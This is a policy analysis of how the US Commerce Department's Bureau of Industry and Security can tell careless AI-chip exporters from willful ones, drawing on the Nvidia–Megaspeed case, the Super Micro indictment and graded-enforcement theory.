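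BIS could get a much better estimate of how much diversion is deliberate by picking shipments with missing chips at random and examining how each seller handled the order. A random sample wouldn't favor cases with proof of intent, as prosecutors do. If 70 sellers in a sample of 100 had failed to act on a red flag, the true share among all such shipments would probably be between 61% and 79%. BIS would need location checks to find the missing chips and foreign governments' help to see many of the files. Its investigators would also have to decide, often from only a few emails and invoices, whether each seller who failed to act had missed the red flag or chosen not to look.

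## Whether an enforcer can tell carelessness from willful blindness

Penalties that depend on what a seller knew work only if BIS can find that out. BIS also has to decide which sellers to investigate. If few sellers are willful violators, even a fairly accurate method of choosing will mostly select honest ones.

### Screening 1,000 resellers

The numbers in this illustration are invented. BIS screens 1,000 resellers by looking at their owners, trading history and order sizes. Fifty of them divert chips willfully. The screen flags 80% of these and 10% of the other 950, which count as honest here even if they are careless.

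| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The screen is right about 895 of the 1,000 firms, but only 30% of the firms it flags are willful.

If distributors stopped supplying every flagged firm, 40 willful resellers and 95 honest ones would lose their supply. The 865 firms still in the trade would include 10 willful ones, or 1.2%. Excluding the flagged firms might be worth it if each willful reseller would otherwise divert 2,000 chips a year, because exclusion would then stop the diversion of as many as 80,000 chips a year. But the 10 unflagged willful resellers could take over the excluded firms' customers and tell suppliers that they had passed BIS's screen.

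BIS could instead investigate the 135 flagged firms before anyone cuts them off. Suppose its investigators identify 80% of the willful firms among them and wrongly condemn 10% of the honest ones. BIS would then exclude 32 willful firms and about 10 honest ones, so 77% of the excluded firms would be willful. But eight more willful firms would escape, for a total of 18.

This improvement depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. A new reseller with few records might look suspicious in both checks for that reason. If the investigators wrongly condemned half of the 95 honest firms, only 40% of the excluded firms would be willful. Counting the servers at the customer's building is therefore a better second check than searching the company registers again, but it is slower. At two weeks per firm, one officer would need more than five years to investigate all 135 firms.

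The results also depend heavily on how many resellers are willful to begin with, which nobody knows. If w is the willful share of all resellers, the willful share of flagged firms is

0.8w / (0.8w + 0.1(1 − w))

| Willful share of all resellers | Willful share of flagged resellers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 89% |

Excluding every flagged firm looks reasonable in the bottom row and very unfair in the top one.

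The screen is even worse at separating careless firms from willful ones, because red flags show how suspicious a sale looked, and a careless seller's sales can look as suspicious as a smuggler's. Suppose 150 of the 950 honest resellers are careless, and they account for 60 of the 95 false alarms. The flagged group then contains 40 willful firms, 60 careless ones and 35 careful ones. The screen is still useful, since about three quarters of these firms need some kind of attention.

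### The sales to Megaspeed

Investigators can have subpoenas and sworn testimony and still disagree about what a seller knew. The most prominent example is Nvidia's business with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 on, including more than 136,000 processors. That is well below the $7.5 billion of shipments that Megaspeed allegedly funneled to Chinese firms, so at least one figure is wrong or they cover different things.

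Several reports suggest that chips went astray. Indonesian officials had found racks with the processors missing. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips turned up in late November in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

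According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it cooperated with US inspections, and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors. A thorough census could show how many processors are missing, but not what Nvidia believed when it sold them.

### What Nvidia checked

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, described the company's checks to two House committees on December 2. A committee aide pointed out that when Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer in 2023, Megaspeed had no reported revenue and its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company only days earlier. Teter agreed that the review "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

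Both facts can have innocent explanations. A new cloud company has no revenue until it has chips to rent out, and many legitimate businesses belong to holding companies with no operations. But BIS's standing guidance treats a customer's limited business history as a red flag, and a company with no revenue must be getting the money for its chips from someone else. If Nvidia asked who was paying and got a convincing answer, its files should contain a record of that.

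Nvidia's best evidence against willful blindness is that it later asked to inspect Megaspeed's Malaysian facilities and, when Megaspeed refused, put the company on its "no-sell" list at Teter's direction. A seller trying to avoid the facts would have had little reason to ask. Nvidia also gave up one of its biggest customers 17 months before BIS restricted sales to Megaspeed. Teter testified that nobody had raised a concern about diversion by Megaspeed and that he still didn't think he knew of any.

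Critics can reply that the visit came only after Nvidia had sold most of the chips. US officials have reportedly identified gaps in Nvidia's due diligence (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Teter said Nvidia didn't tell the government when it blocked Megaspeed, although a lawyer for the company did at some point tell a White House official. Other sellers could therefore keep supplying Megaspeed without knowing that Nvidia had stopped.

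Teter defended Nvidia's inability to track its chips by comparing them to Dell laptops and to the Toyota trucks that ended up with the militant group ISIS. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate that diversion probably came from his "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic reports. Both points are reasonable for a server that changes hands three times, but they are weaker for Megaspeed, which Nvidia had reviewed itself and which acquired more than 136,000 processors. A seller would probably question a new company that wanted so many units.

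The public evidence seems to fit a poor review in 2023 better than a deliberate effort not to know, though it doesn't prove either. To show willful blindness, investigators would need evidence that someone at Nvidia suspected diversion before mid-2025 and chose not to find out more.

Nvidia's state of mind would not matter for any unlicensed sale it made to Megaspeed while Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, cites corporate records connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. But past investment doesn't establish that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent at the time of a sale.

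### What the government told Nvidia

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but apparently never formally told Nvidia to stop selling to it. Nvidia says that when it blocked Megaspeed in June 2025, Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List and Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter about it (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). BIS uses these letters to tell a seller that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer.

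Nvidia did have an informal warning. Commerce Department investigators had asked for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. The request didn't accuse Megaspeed of anything or require Nvidia to stop, but it would have made any later sale much harder to explain. Nvidia blocked the company the next month. (A summary of CNBC's reporting, Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), dates the block to October, but Nvidia and the US authorities both give June.)

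The short gap between the request and the block is consistent with two explanations. Nvidia may have recognized the request as a warning sign and acted promptly, or it may have acted only because it knew officials were looking. Teter's account of the refused site visit supports the first explanation, and dated emails about the visit could show which is correct.

Some Democrats blame the administration as well as Nvidia. Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why officials did not share their concerns with Nvidia. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has sent since January 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to Scott's committee on December 17.

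Reports also conflict about why the Commerce Department halted its own inquiry. The New York Times reported that the work stopped after Nvidia intervened, according to Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more ordinary reason, as prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand aside during a criminal investigation. Both accounts could be true. If Nvidia did intervene, that would show only that it knew about the inquiry by then, and it already knew from the records request.

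### Huang's statements to the House and Senate

Jensen Huang answered questions from the two House committees behind closed doors on December 1 and testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares the written statements Huang prepared for each appearance.

| Subject | House, December 1 | Senate, December 3 |
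|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | It "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" | "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" |
| Nvidia's compliance | He believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws | Nvidia has a responsibility to comply fully, with no assurance about the past |
| Nvidia's other customers | He believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them | The same belief, plus an admission that no company can stop smuggling alone |

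The first version is about what Megaspeed did, while the second is about what Huang believed, so the second could be true even if Megaspeed had diverted every chip it bought. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the change stood out to him.

A change like this is weak evidence of guilt. Huang had just spent about 12 hours answering questions and, according to Meeks, had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. In the Senate statement, he cited recent media reports about Megaspeed and said he wanted to "get to the bottom of this." An honest witness who had learned something new would also have revised the statement, as would a witness whose lawyers had noticed that the first version was risky.

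Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" to national security risks and complained that Huang kept saying he didn't know or recall. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican majority reports that Huang, who had 27 days to prepare, did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made, why it had stopped selling, or how much it had earned.

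These gaps are striking for a customer of this size, and they support Meeks's complaint that nobody at Nvidia seemed to be in charge of export controls. But they don't show that Huang deliberately avoided the facts when the sales took place, because he may have forgotten them by December 2026 or left them to subordinates. To prove willful blindness, an enforcer would have to show that he suspected diversion while Nvidia was still selling and arranged not to learn more. The charge against Nvidia itself doesn't depend on Huang's memory, because the law can attribute employees' knowledge to the company.

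Huang and Teter also appear to disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Teter said he told Huang "right away", while Huang testified that he was not immediately aware of it, according to The Straits Times. Senator Ruben Gallego accused Huang of lying. But according to Bot Mutiny's summary, CNBC reported that Huang could not recall when he learned of the block, which is compatible with Teter's account. Whoever is right, the dispute is about a decision to stop selling, so it reveals little about what either man knew during the earlier sales.

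Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, bears on what he knew because it gave him a direct way to ask about Megaspeed's business and perhaps a reason not to. He told the Senate that the relationship continued after Nvidia's block and after he learned that the Singapore authorities had detained her. By then Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, so anything he learned afterward can't show what he knew when it sold the chips. Nobody has published evidence that she told him about diversion. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 6 that the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law.

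### What the December indictment alleges

In a December 8 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses Shuwei Shao, the alleged financier, and two former Super Micro insiders, Wally Liaw and Steven Chang, of diverting servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed is not a defendant, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Nvidia is not a defendant either, and says it is cooperating with the government.

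The allegations contradict Huang's first statement about Megaspeed much more directly than his second. They do not show that he knew the first was false, since Shao and the others allegedly hid the scheme from the companies that supplied the chips.

The evidence against Liaw is far more direct than anything public about Nvidia. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes messages quoted by prosecutors. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. A broker, Willy Sun, told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it couldn't pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

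If the messages are genuine, it is hard to see how Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, could have been merely careless. Sun told him about the obstacle, and he allegedly answered by putting another name on the order.

Super Micro's hold also shows that a seller could find reasons to refuse Megaspeed four months before Nvidia did. This doesn't prove that Nvidia should have refused Megaspeed in 2023, when less was known about the company. But if Super Micro had reported its decision to BIS, and BIS had warned Nvidia, Nvidia would have had to explain any further sales.

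### Which evidence separates the states of mind

Evidence helps distinguish willful sellers from careless ones if it is much more likely to be found at a willful seller. In the screening illustration, the odds that a flagged firm is willful are 40 to 95. If investigators find something that is five times as likely at a willful firm as at an honest one, it multiplies those odds by five, to 200 to 95, or a 68% chance that the firm is willful. The multipliers below are invented, and only their order is meant to be informative.

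| What investigators find | Times as likely at a willful firm | Chance that the flagged firm is willful |
|---|---|---|
| The firm reported the diversion before anyone asked | One fifth | 8% |
| The delivery address belongs to a shipping company | 2 | 46% |
| Managers ignored an employee's warning | 5 | 68% |
| The firm supplied the same customer again after a formal notice | 20 | 89% |
| The firm falsified delivery records | 100 | 98% |

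Altered records are strong evidence of willfulness because a careless seller has no reason to falsify them. Careless staff may file the wrong address, but they don't build dummy servers for inspectors to count, as people in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Investigators still have to find out who altered the records, because a front company can give forged papers to an honest reseller.

Private messages can be just as revealing, particularly if the writer describes the true buyer or explains how to hide it. But a joke about China may mean nothing. The absence of incriminating messages should count only slightly in a seller's favor, because a salesperson who has had legal advice will probably discuss a suspicious sale by phone.

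An **ignored warning** shows that somebody inside the company saw a problem, but not that the right person did. Nvidia's board, for example, is investigating a former executive's relationship with a former Super Micro executive, along with possible export control violations. According to Bot Mutiny, a recent Nvidia securities filing says that the outcomes of earlier hotline reports involving the former Nvidia executive had not reached the appropriate personnel. The hotline may have been badly run, or someone may have buried the reports. Investigators would need to learn who read the reports, who closed them and whether that person benefited from the sales.

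Repeated conduct is easier to interpret because the seller has had a chance to correct its mistake. Liaw allegedly invited Shao to order another 256 servers in July 2025, five months after Super Micro's hold. Teter testified that Nvidia had blocked several prospective deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would buy the servers, which is a better response. But a company that has stopped several suspicious deals through one server maker has more reason to look closely at that server maker's next order.

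The value of **prompt disclosure** as evidence depends mostly on its timing. A seller that reports missing servers before it has any reason to expect an investigation gives up a good chance of never getting caught, which few smugglers would do. A report made the day after a subpoena arrives is much weaker evidence of honesty. Silence is also ambiguous, since a careless firm may not know that anything is missing and an honest one may fear a fine.

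Willful blindness is the hardest state of mind to prove because a seller who succeeds in avoiding the facts leaves little evidence behind. An enforcer can compare how the seller treated different customers. If a reseller asks for the installation address on 95 of 100 orders, and the five exceptions are its five largest orders from new companies, it probably did not just forget. A reseller that never asks for an address may only be careless.

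This works better for large American companies than for small foreign resellers, whose messages BIS may never see. A reseller's owner who works alone may also have had no colleague to warn him in writing.

### How a formal notice ends a plea of ignorance

BIS can make this evidence easier to get by telling sellers what it suspects. If it sends a server maker an "is informed" letter about a customer, the company needs a license for the sales the letter covers. If the company ships without one, BIS doesn't have to prove that the company knew where the goods would end up. The company also can't plausibly claim that it didn't know it needed a license, which helps prosecutors show willfulness.

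An Entity List entry does something similar for every seller at once. Publication in the Federal Register is legal notice to everyone, although a prosecutor would still want to show that whoever approved the sale had seen the entry. BIS can also send a milder "red flag" letter, which warns a seller about a customer without imposing a license requirement. The seller must then look into the customer before shipping again, and an enforcer can check the seller's file to see whether it did.

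Suppose BIS sent each of the 135 flagged resellers an "is informed" letter about its most suspicious customer. If 5% of the honest resellers and 60% of the willful ones went on supplying that customer without a license, BIS would catch about 5 honest firms and 24 willful ones. About 83% of those caught would be willful, and BIS would have proof that every firm it caught had committed a violation. Investigators would judge what a reseller did after a dated letter, which is much easier than reconstructing what its owner thought two years earlier.

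The letter would not catch the other 16 willful resellers, which would presumably switch from the named customer to a new front company. It also wouldn't prove that every remaining violation was deliberate. A clerk may not have seen the letter, or the screening software may have missed a different spelling of the customer's name. Nor would the letter be evidence about sales made before it arrived. If BIS had sent Nvidia a letter about Megaspeed in 2024, that would have established that Nvidia knew about the license requirement from then on, but not whether Nvidia should have been suspicious in 2023.

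Investigators may have good reasons not to send a seller a warning. A seller that suddenly asks a customer for a license will alert the customer, who can then move the chips and delete the messages. Waiting lets officials follow the shipments and identify more of the people involved. But more chips may reach China in the meantime, and sellers that would have stopped if BIS had told them can truthfully say that it never did.

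## Whether one system can treat the two kinds of violator differently

A warning stops some sellers but not others, and BIS usually has to respond before it knows which kind it is dealing with. If it starts gently with everyone, smugglers can violate the rules once without serious punishment. Starting harshly may ruin companies that would have corrected their mistakes themselves, and it gives others a reason to hide theirs. Any system that treats the two kinds of violator differently therefore has to sort sellers partly by how they react to BIS's first response.

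### From a letter to an indictment

Under the enforcement procedures in BIS's *Part 766* and the agency's other rules, BIS can choose among these responses, listed roughly from mildest to harshest:

| Measure | What it requires | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Too little evidence, or conduct too minor for a response | Within 60 days for minor violations that the firm disclosed |
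| Warning letter | Signs that a violation may have occurred | The same |
| Settlement with training, audits or a suspended penalty | A violation, and the firm's agreement | Often years after the sale |
| Changing or revoking a license | An apparent violation, and a license to revoke | Immediately |
| Unverified List | An end-use check that BIS could not complete satisfactorily | Weeks or months |
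| Temporary denial order | Evidence of an "imminent" violation | Immediately, for up to 180 days |
| Longer denial order | A settlement, a decision on formal charges, or a criminal conviction | Normally within a year once a firm contests charges |
| Entity List | Specific facts suggesting a risk to national security or foreign policy, and a majority vote of several agencies | No hearing, but about two years for Megaspeed |
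| Referral for prosecution | Evidence of willfulness that could persuade a jury | Usually years |

BIS uses mild measures far more often than harsh ones. In fiscal 2025 it sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. A warning letter isn't a formal finding that anyone broke the law, and BIS can reopen the matter if it learns more. The letter also becomes part of the firm's record, which officials consider when setting any later penalty.

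A company on the Unverified List can still buy many goods, but its suppliers cannot use license exceptions (standing permissions to ship without applying for a license) and must get a signed statement from it before some other sales. A full denial order bars anyone from supplying the company with goods subject to the EAR.

Harsher measures can also be quick. A senior BIS official can issue a temporary denial order without a hearing or a prior warning letter. BIS staff must show that a violation is about to happen or that further violations are likely, for instance because the earlier one was deliberate or covert "rather than technical or negligent". The regulations therefore already contain a fast measure meant mainly for willful violators.

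### The brush maker's settlement

Coastal PVA Technology, a small California company, makes brushes for cleaning the silicon wafers used to make chips. Between 2021 and 2024, it sold about $400,000 of brushes and related products through two Chinese distributors to two units of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC that were on the Entity List. The company knew where the goods were going. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026) lists 18 violations and attributes them to inadequate compliance controls. A senior executive said the company hadn't known it needed a license, and the company stopped the sales once BIS explained the rule.

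BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty but suspended it for a year because Coastal showed it had limited ability to pay. The company's compliance staff had six months to complete training, and Coastal had to tell BIS in advance which course they would take (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Coastal also had nine months to audit its compliance program and send BIS the results. If Coastal meets these conditions and commits no further violations, BIS will waive the penalty (KPMG, 2026).

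This is about as close as BIS comes to retraining a careless company. Michael Huneke, the lawyer who helped develop the "high probability" argument, told Global Investigations Review that a year is "not a lot of time" for a company, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Suspends $1.7m Fine on California Semiconductor Tool Company* (2026). The threat behind the settlement is also a little odd, because if Coastal breaks the rules again, BIS will demand $1.7 million from a company it has already found would struggle to pay.

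A suspended denial order would probably deter a small reseller better than a fine, because the reseller can empty its bank account to avoid paying but can't do business without suppliers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS imposed a two-year suspended denial, a 12-month internal audit and a training course on a man who had ordered ballistic helmets and rifle scopes for resale in Mexico. Large companies can receive a suspended denial on top of a fine. Applied Materials accepted a three-year one, which BIS can activate if the company misses a payment or either of its audit deadlines in July 2027 and July 2028, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

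However, BIS has also given these terms to a willful violator. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe a company that knew its goods were going to Iran and took steps to hide this from regulators. BIS fined it and required three annual audits and training for all employees, but conditionally suspended its three-year denial order. The company already knew the sales were illegal, so the training can't have been the important part. The audits might have been useful, but a company that had deceived regulators once was a poor candidate for keeping its export privileges.

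### Starting with persuasion

The best-known theory of graded enforcement comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. They argued that a regulator that always punishes wastes money on court cases and antagonizes companies that are willing to comply, while one that always persuades lets unscrupulous companies exploit it. They therefore proposed that a regulator begin with persuasion, move to warnings and then to civil and criminal penalties if the company doesn't respond, and finally take away its license. When the company starts to comply, the regulator should ease off. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the bottom, provided that companies believed the regulator would use the penalties at the top.

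The theory draws on tit for tat, a game theory strategy in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The strategy works when both players expect to keep dealing with each other, because a company that cheats today gains once but loses the benefits of cooperation in every later round.

BIS had some success with this approach in China, where the government has to approve American end-use checks and had been delaying them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government kept preventing a check on a company, BIS would put the company on the Unverified List and then, if the obstruction continued, on the Entity List. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* credits the policy with eliminating the backlog of checks in China. That is the agency's own assessment, but it is plausible, because Chinese officials deal with BIS every year and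 could see which companies would suffer next.

Even a company with a lot to lose may look for a way around a rule after being notified of it. In September 2020, BIS informed Applied Materials by letter that it now needed a license for certain sales to SMIC. The company feared that waiting for a license could put $1 billion a year in business at risk, Kharon (2026) reports, and made its move to South Korea instead. BIS announced the penalty for that move more than five years after the letter, and tit for tat is a weak threat when the response takes that long.

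BIS may also be neglecting persuasion. In March 2025 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, urged officials to limit their conversations with industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025). But exporters could still ask BIS questions. One of its offices answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, nearly 4,800 more than the year before, although some of that increase may reflect confusion about the rules.

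### The cost of a free first offense

Suppose a crooked reseller keeps diverting $3 million server orders to China, and BIS has a 25% chance of detecting each one. On average, BIS first catches the reseller on its fourth order. If BIS then shuts it down, an average of $12 million of servers will have gone to China. If BIS only sends a warning and waits for a second offense, the reseller will have diverted another four orders, on average, by the time BIS catches it again.

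The result depends much less on the warning than on what comes with it:

| What BIS does after the first detection | Further diversion before the second detection, on average |
|---|---|
| Sends a warning | $12 million |
| Sends a warning and raises the chance of detection to 80% | $3.75 million |
| Sends a warning and limits orders to $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| Does all of these | $375,000 |

These numbers are invented, and a sensible smuggler would stop or change names after the warning. But they suggest that BIS can punish violators leniently if it supervises them strictly. An honest reseller would lose some large orders for a few months, which is much better than losing its business. The economist Winston Harrington made a related argument in 1988, showing that a regulator with weak fines can get more compliance by inspecting past violators more often, because companies then obey partly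 to stay out of the closely watched group.

### Companies that exist for one order

Ayres and Braithwaite's theory does not obviously apply to a front company set up to place a single order, because such a company has no future dealings with BIS to protect. By the time a warning letter reaches its registered address, the servers are in Shenzhen and the owner has registered another company.

One reply is to check buyers before the sale, so that they have to earn the first round of cooperation. A license requirement does this if officials verify what the application says. BIS rarely does so in person. Only 54 of the 1,840 end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2025 took place before it decided on a license, and it processed roughly 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025. Most of those applications didn't involve AI chips, and BIS can also check a buyer without a visit. Still, finding out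 that a data center doesn't exist is far more useful before the servers ship than afterward. BIS could concentrate its early visits on large first orders from new companies, where a front company is most useful to a willful violator.

Another reply is that the people behind a new company have often been in the trade before. Shuwei Shao, for instance, allegedly worked through several companies of his own. Persuasion and escalation can work on people who want to stay in the trade, provided that their records carry over from one company to the next.

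BIS can extend a denial order to anyone connected with the violator through ownership, control, a position of responsibility or other business ties, including connections formed after the order. It must normally give the person notice and a chance to object, but it can skip both when it first issues a temporary denial order. When BIS sets a penalty, it can also count the past violations of a company's owners, directors and officers against the company.

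All of this requires BIS to know who those people are. A smuggler can pay a cousin or a stranger to sign the registration papers, and BIS must still find each new company before adding it to an order. Distributors could help by checking the identity documents of every reseller's owners and managers and comparing the names with a shared record of past violations. Hiring a stand-in would then cost the smuggler money and add another person who might talk. These checks would not stop a well-funded network, and they could hurt an honest salesperson who had once worked for a crooked reseller, so BIS would need to distinguish the people who ran a scheme from those who only worked in the same office.

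A front company may buy chips only once, but the distributor that supplies its reseller restocks regularly and is easier to find. If BIS reduces a distributor's privileges when several of its resellers sell to fronts, the distributor has a reason to screen new resellers, even though BIS has no lasting relationship with the fronts.

### Rewarding a good record

Escalation works better when a company has something to gain by behaving well. BIS's main reward is Validated End User status, which lets a buyer receive specified goods without a license for each shipment. In return, the buyer accepts vetting, reporting and site visits, and BIS can revoke the status. The January 2025 due diligence rule created a similar reward for approved chip designers and packaging companies, which can qualify for license exceptions, as Miller & Chevalier explain. Resellers have no equivalent, and the closest proposal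 is Aarne and Grunewald's license exemption for audited exports. They compare the work of running it to that of running the Validated End User program.

A reward also makes it safer to trust a reseller with larger orders. The owner with $200,000 in the company and five more years of honest profits at $150,000 a year would lose $950,000 if caught. With a 25% chance of getting caught and a smuggler who pays a 10% premium, diverting an order becomes profitable on average at about $3.2 million. If trusted status doubled the honest profits, that threshold would rise to about $5.7 million, and BIS could set the reseller's order limit below that higher threshold.

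Smugglers are likely to abuse the limit in two ways. A smuggler might behave well for a year, earn a higher limit, and then divert one huge order, so the limit should grow slowly and never exceed what the company's future business is worth. A smuggler might also buy a reseller with a clean record, so a change of ownership should return the company to the lowest limit until BIS has looked at the new owner.

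The reward also has to be reliable. In September 2025 BIS announced that it would remove three Chinese facilities from the Validated End User program at the end of the year. In its annual report, BIS describes the change as closing a "loophole" for Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China and does not accuse the factories of misusing anything. Although BIS may have had good strategic reasons, a data center operator in Johor deciding whether to pay for years of reports and inspections could reasonably conclude that good conduct would not protect its status if U.S. policy changed.

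### Four resellers in a graded system

Suppose distributors in Kuala Lumpur limit every new reseller to small orders, verify its owners, and raise the limit as it builds a record. Four resellers have nevertheless each obtained $3 million of servers that ended up in China. BIS, with the distributors' help, could respond as follows:

| Reseller | First response | Trigger for escalation | Remaining risk |
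|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained:** it didn't know that a buyer's Chinese parent mattered | A warning letter, a compulsory course and a $300,000 order limit until staff pass it | The same mistake after the course | Trained staff leave, or the rules change again |
| **Negligent:** it knew the rules but didn't investigate a four-month-old buyer | A settlement with an outside audit, a suspended denial order and the same order limit | A missed audit or another neglected red flag | Another buyer deceives it before the audit |
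| **Willfully blind:** it never asked for the delivery address on its largest orders | The same settlement, plus an independent check of each end user before shipment | Any shipment without that check, or proof that managers told staff not to ask | It collects plausible answers that it suspects are false |
| **Front company:** it invented the end user | A temporary denial order, an Entity List proposal and referral for prosecution | None needed, because the false documents are enough | The people behind it return under another name |

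The untrained reseller is in much the same position as Coastal. It can plead ignorance only once, since its course certificate and warning letter would undermine a second plea. BIS should also check whether the reseller told the truth about the first sale. If emails show that the owner had asked a lawyer about Chinese parent companies a month before that sale, the reseller belongs in the third row.

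BIS will find it hardest to tell the negligent reseller from the willfully blind one, and it will sometimes get this wrong, so the two settlements are similar. Under both, someone outside the company must review the customer before the company can place another large order. This limits the damage even if BIS is unsure of the owner's state of mind. The two owners should become easier to tell apart once the checks begin. A negligent owner will probably complain but accept them, while a willfully blind one has to give up the suspicious customers, lie to the inspector, or ship without a check. Lying or shipping without a check moves the case to a denial order or a criminal referral, with much better evidence than BIS had at the settlement.

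A Malaysian reseller might also ignore BIS altogether, because it has no American office and a settlement requires its consent. BIS could then seek a denial order, which American companies must obey and most foreign distributors would not want to risk violating. The prospect of such an order should be enough to make resellers who depend on new Nvidia hardware cooperate, but it would do little to deter an owner who was planning to retire on the proceeds.

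The front company gets neither a course nor a second chance. Since November 2026, it would normally also have needed a license before the servers could come to Malaysia, and a visit to its supposed data center might have stopped the sale. If the network moves to a country with no license requirement, the small initial limit still means it must set up many companies to get the same number of servers. Distributors then have more chances to notice that the companies share a manager, phone number or source of money.

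### What happens when regulators are lenient

BIS has long been lenient toward companies that report themselves. Of the disclosures it received and resolved in fiscal 2005, 55% ended with a finding of no violation and 42% with a warning letter, according to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024), a practitioner said the vast majority still ended in warning letters. Another warned companies against rushing to disclose every potential breach, partly because it wasn't clear which ones BIS would treat as minor.

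More leniency alone doesn't seem to have brought in more disclosures. In June 2022 BIS began resolving most minor disclosures within 60 days. The trade newsletter WTTL reported that BIS had seen no material change in the number of disclosures when it updated the policy the following year. In that update, BIS added the threat of a higher penalty for deliberately not disclosing a violation.

BIS reported in *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) that it received nearly 30% more significant disclosures in the twelve months after its policy changes than in the twelve months before, and nearly 20% more industry tips that produced usable leads. These increases fit the view that companies report more when staying silent becomes riskier. But BIS had also imposed sweeping new controls on Russia and China in 2022, and more rules mean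 more violations to disclose. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the increase the policy changes caused.

In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy on corporate self-disclosure. It replaced a National Security Division policy that had offered less leniency for export crimes, as Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026) explain in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*. Bosch was the first company the division declined to prosecute under the new policy. The department cited Bosch's self-disclosure, cooperation and remediation, but BIS still fined the company $36 million, according to Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The decision not to prosecute might encourage other companies to disclose violations, but the fine might discourage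 them.

Better evidence comes from environmental law. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they were offered immunity from prosecution. In 2011 they found that companies that reported violations and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance, even though regulators inspected them less. This suggests that leniency toward self-reporters need not lead to repeat violations, though companies that choose to report themselves may be unusually willing to improve.

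In a tax experiment in Denmark, Henrik Kleven and colleagues audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and later sent randomly chosen people letters threatening an audit. They reported in 2011 that both audits and letters made people declare more of the income that only they could report. Neither had any effect on income that employers and banks reported separately, where there was already hardly any evasion. If chip sellers behave similarly, BIS would gain most from warnings where it has to rely on what sellers tell it, and an independent report of where the servers are might do more than any letter.

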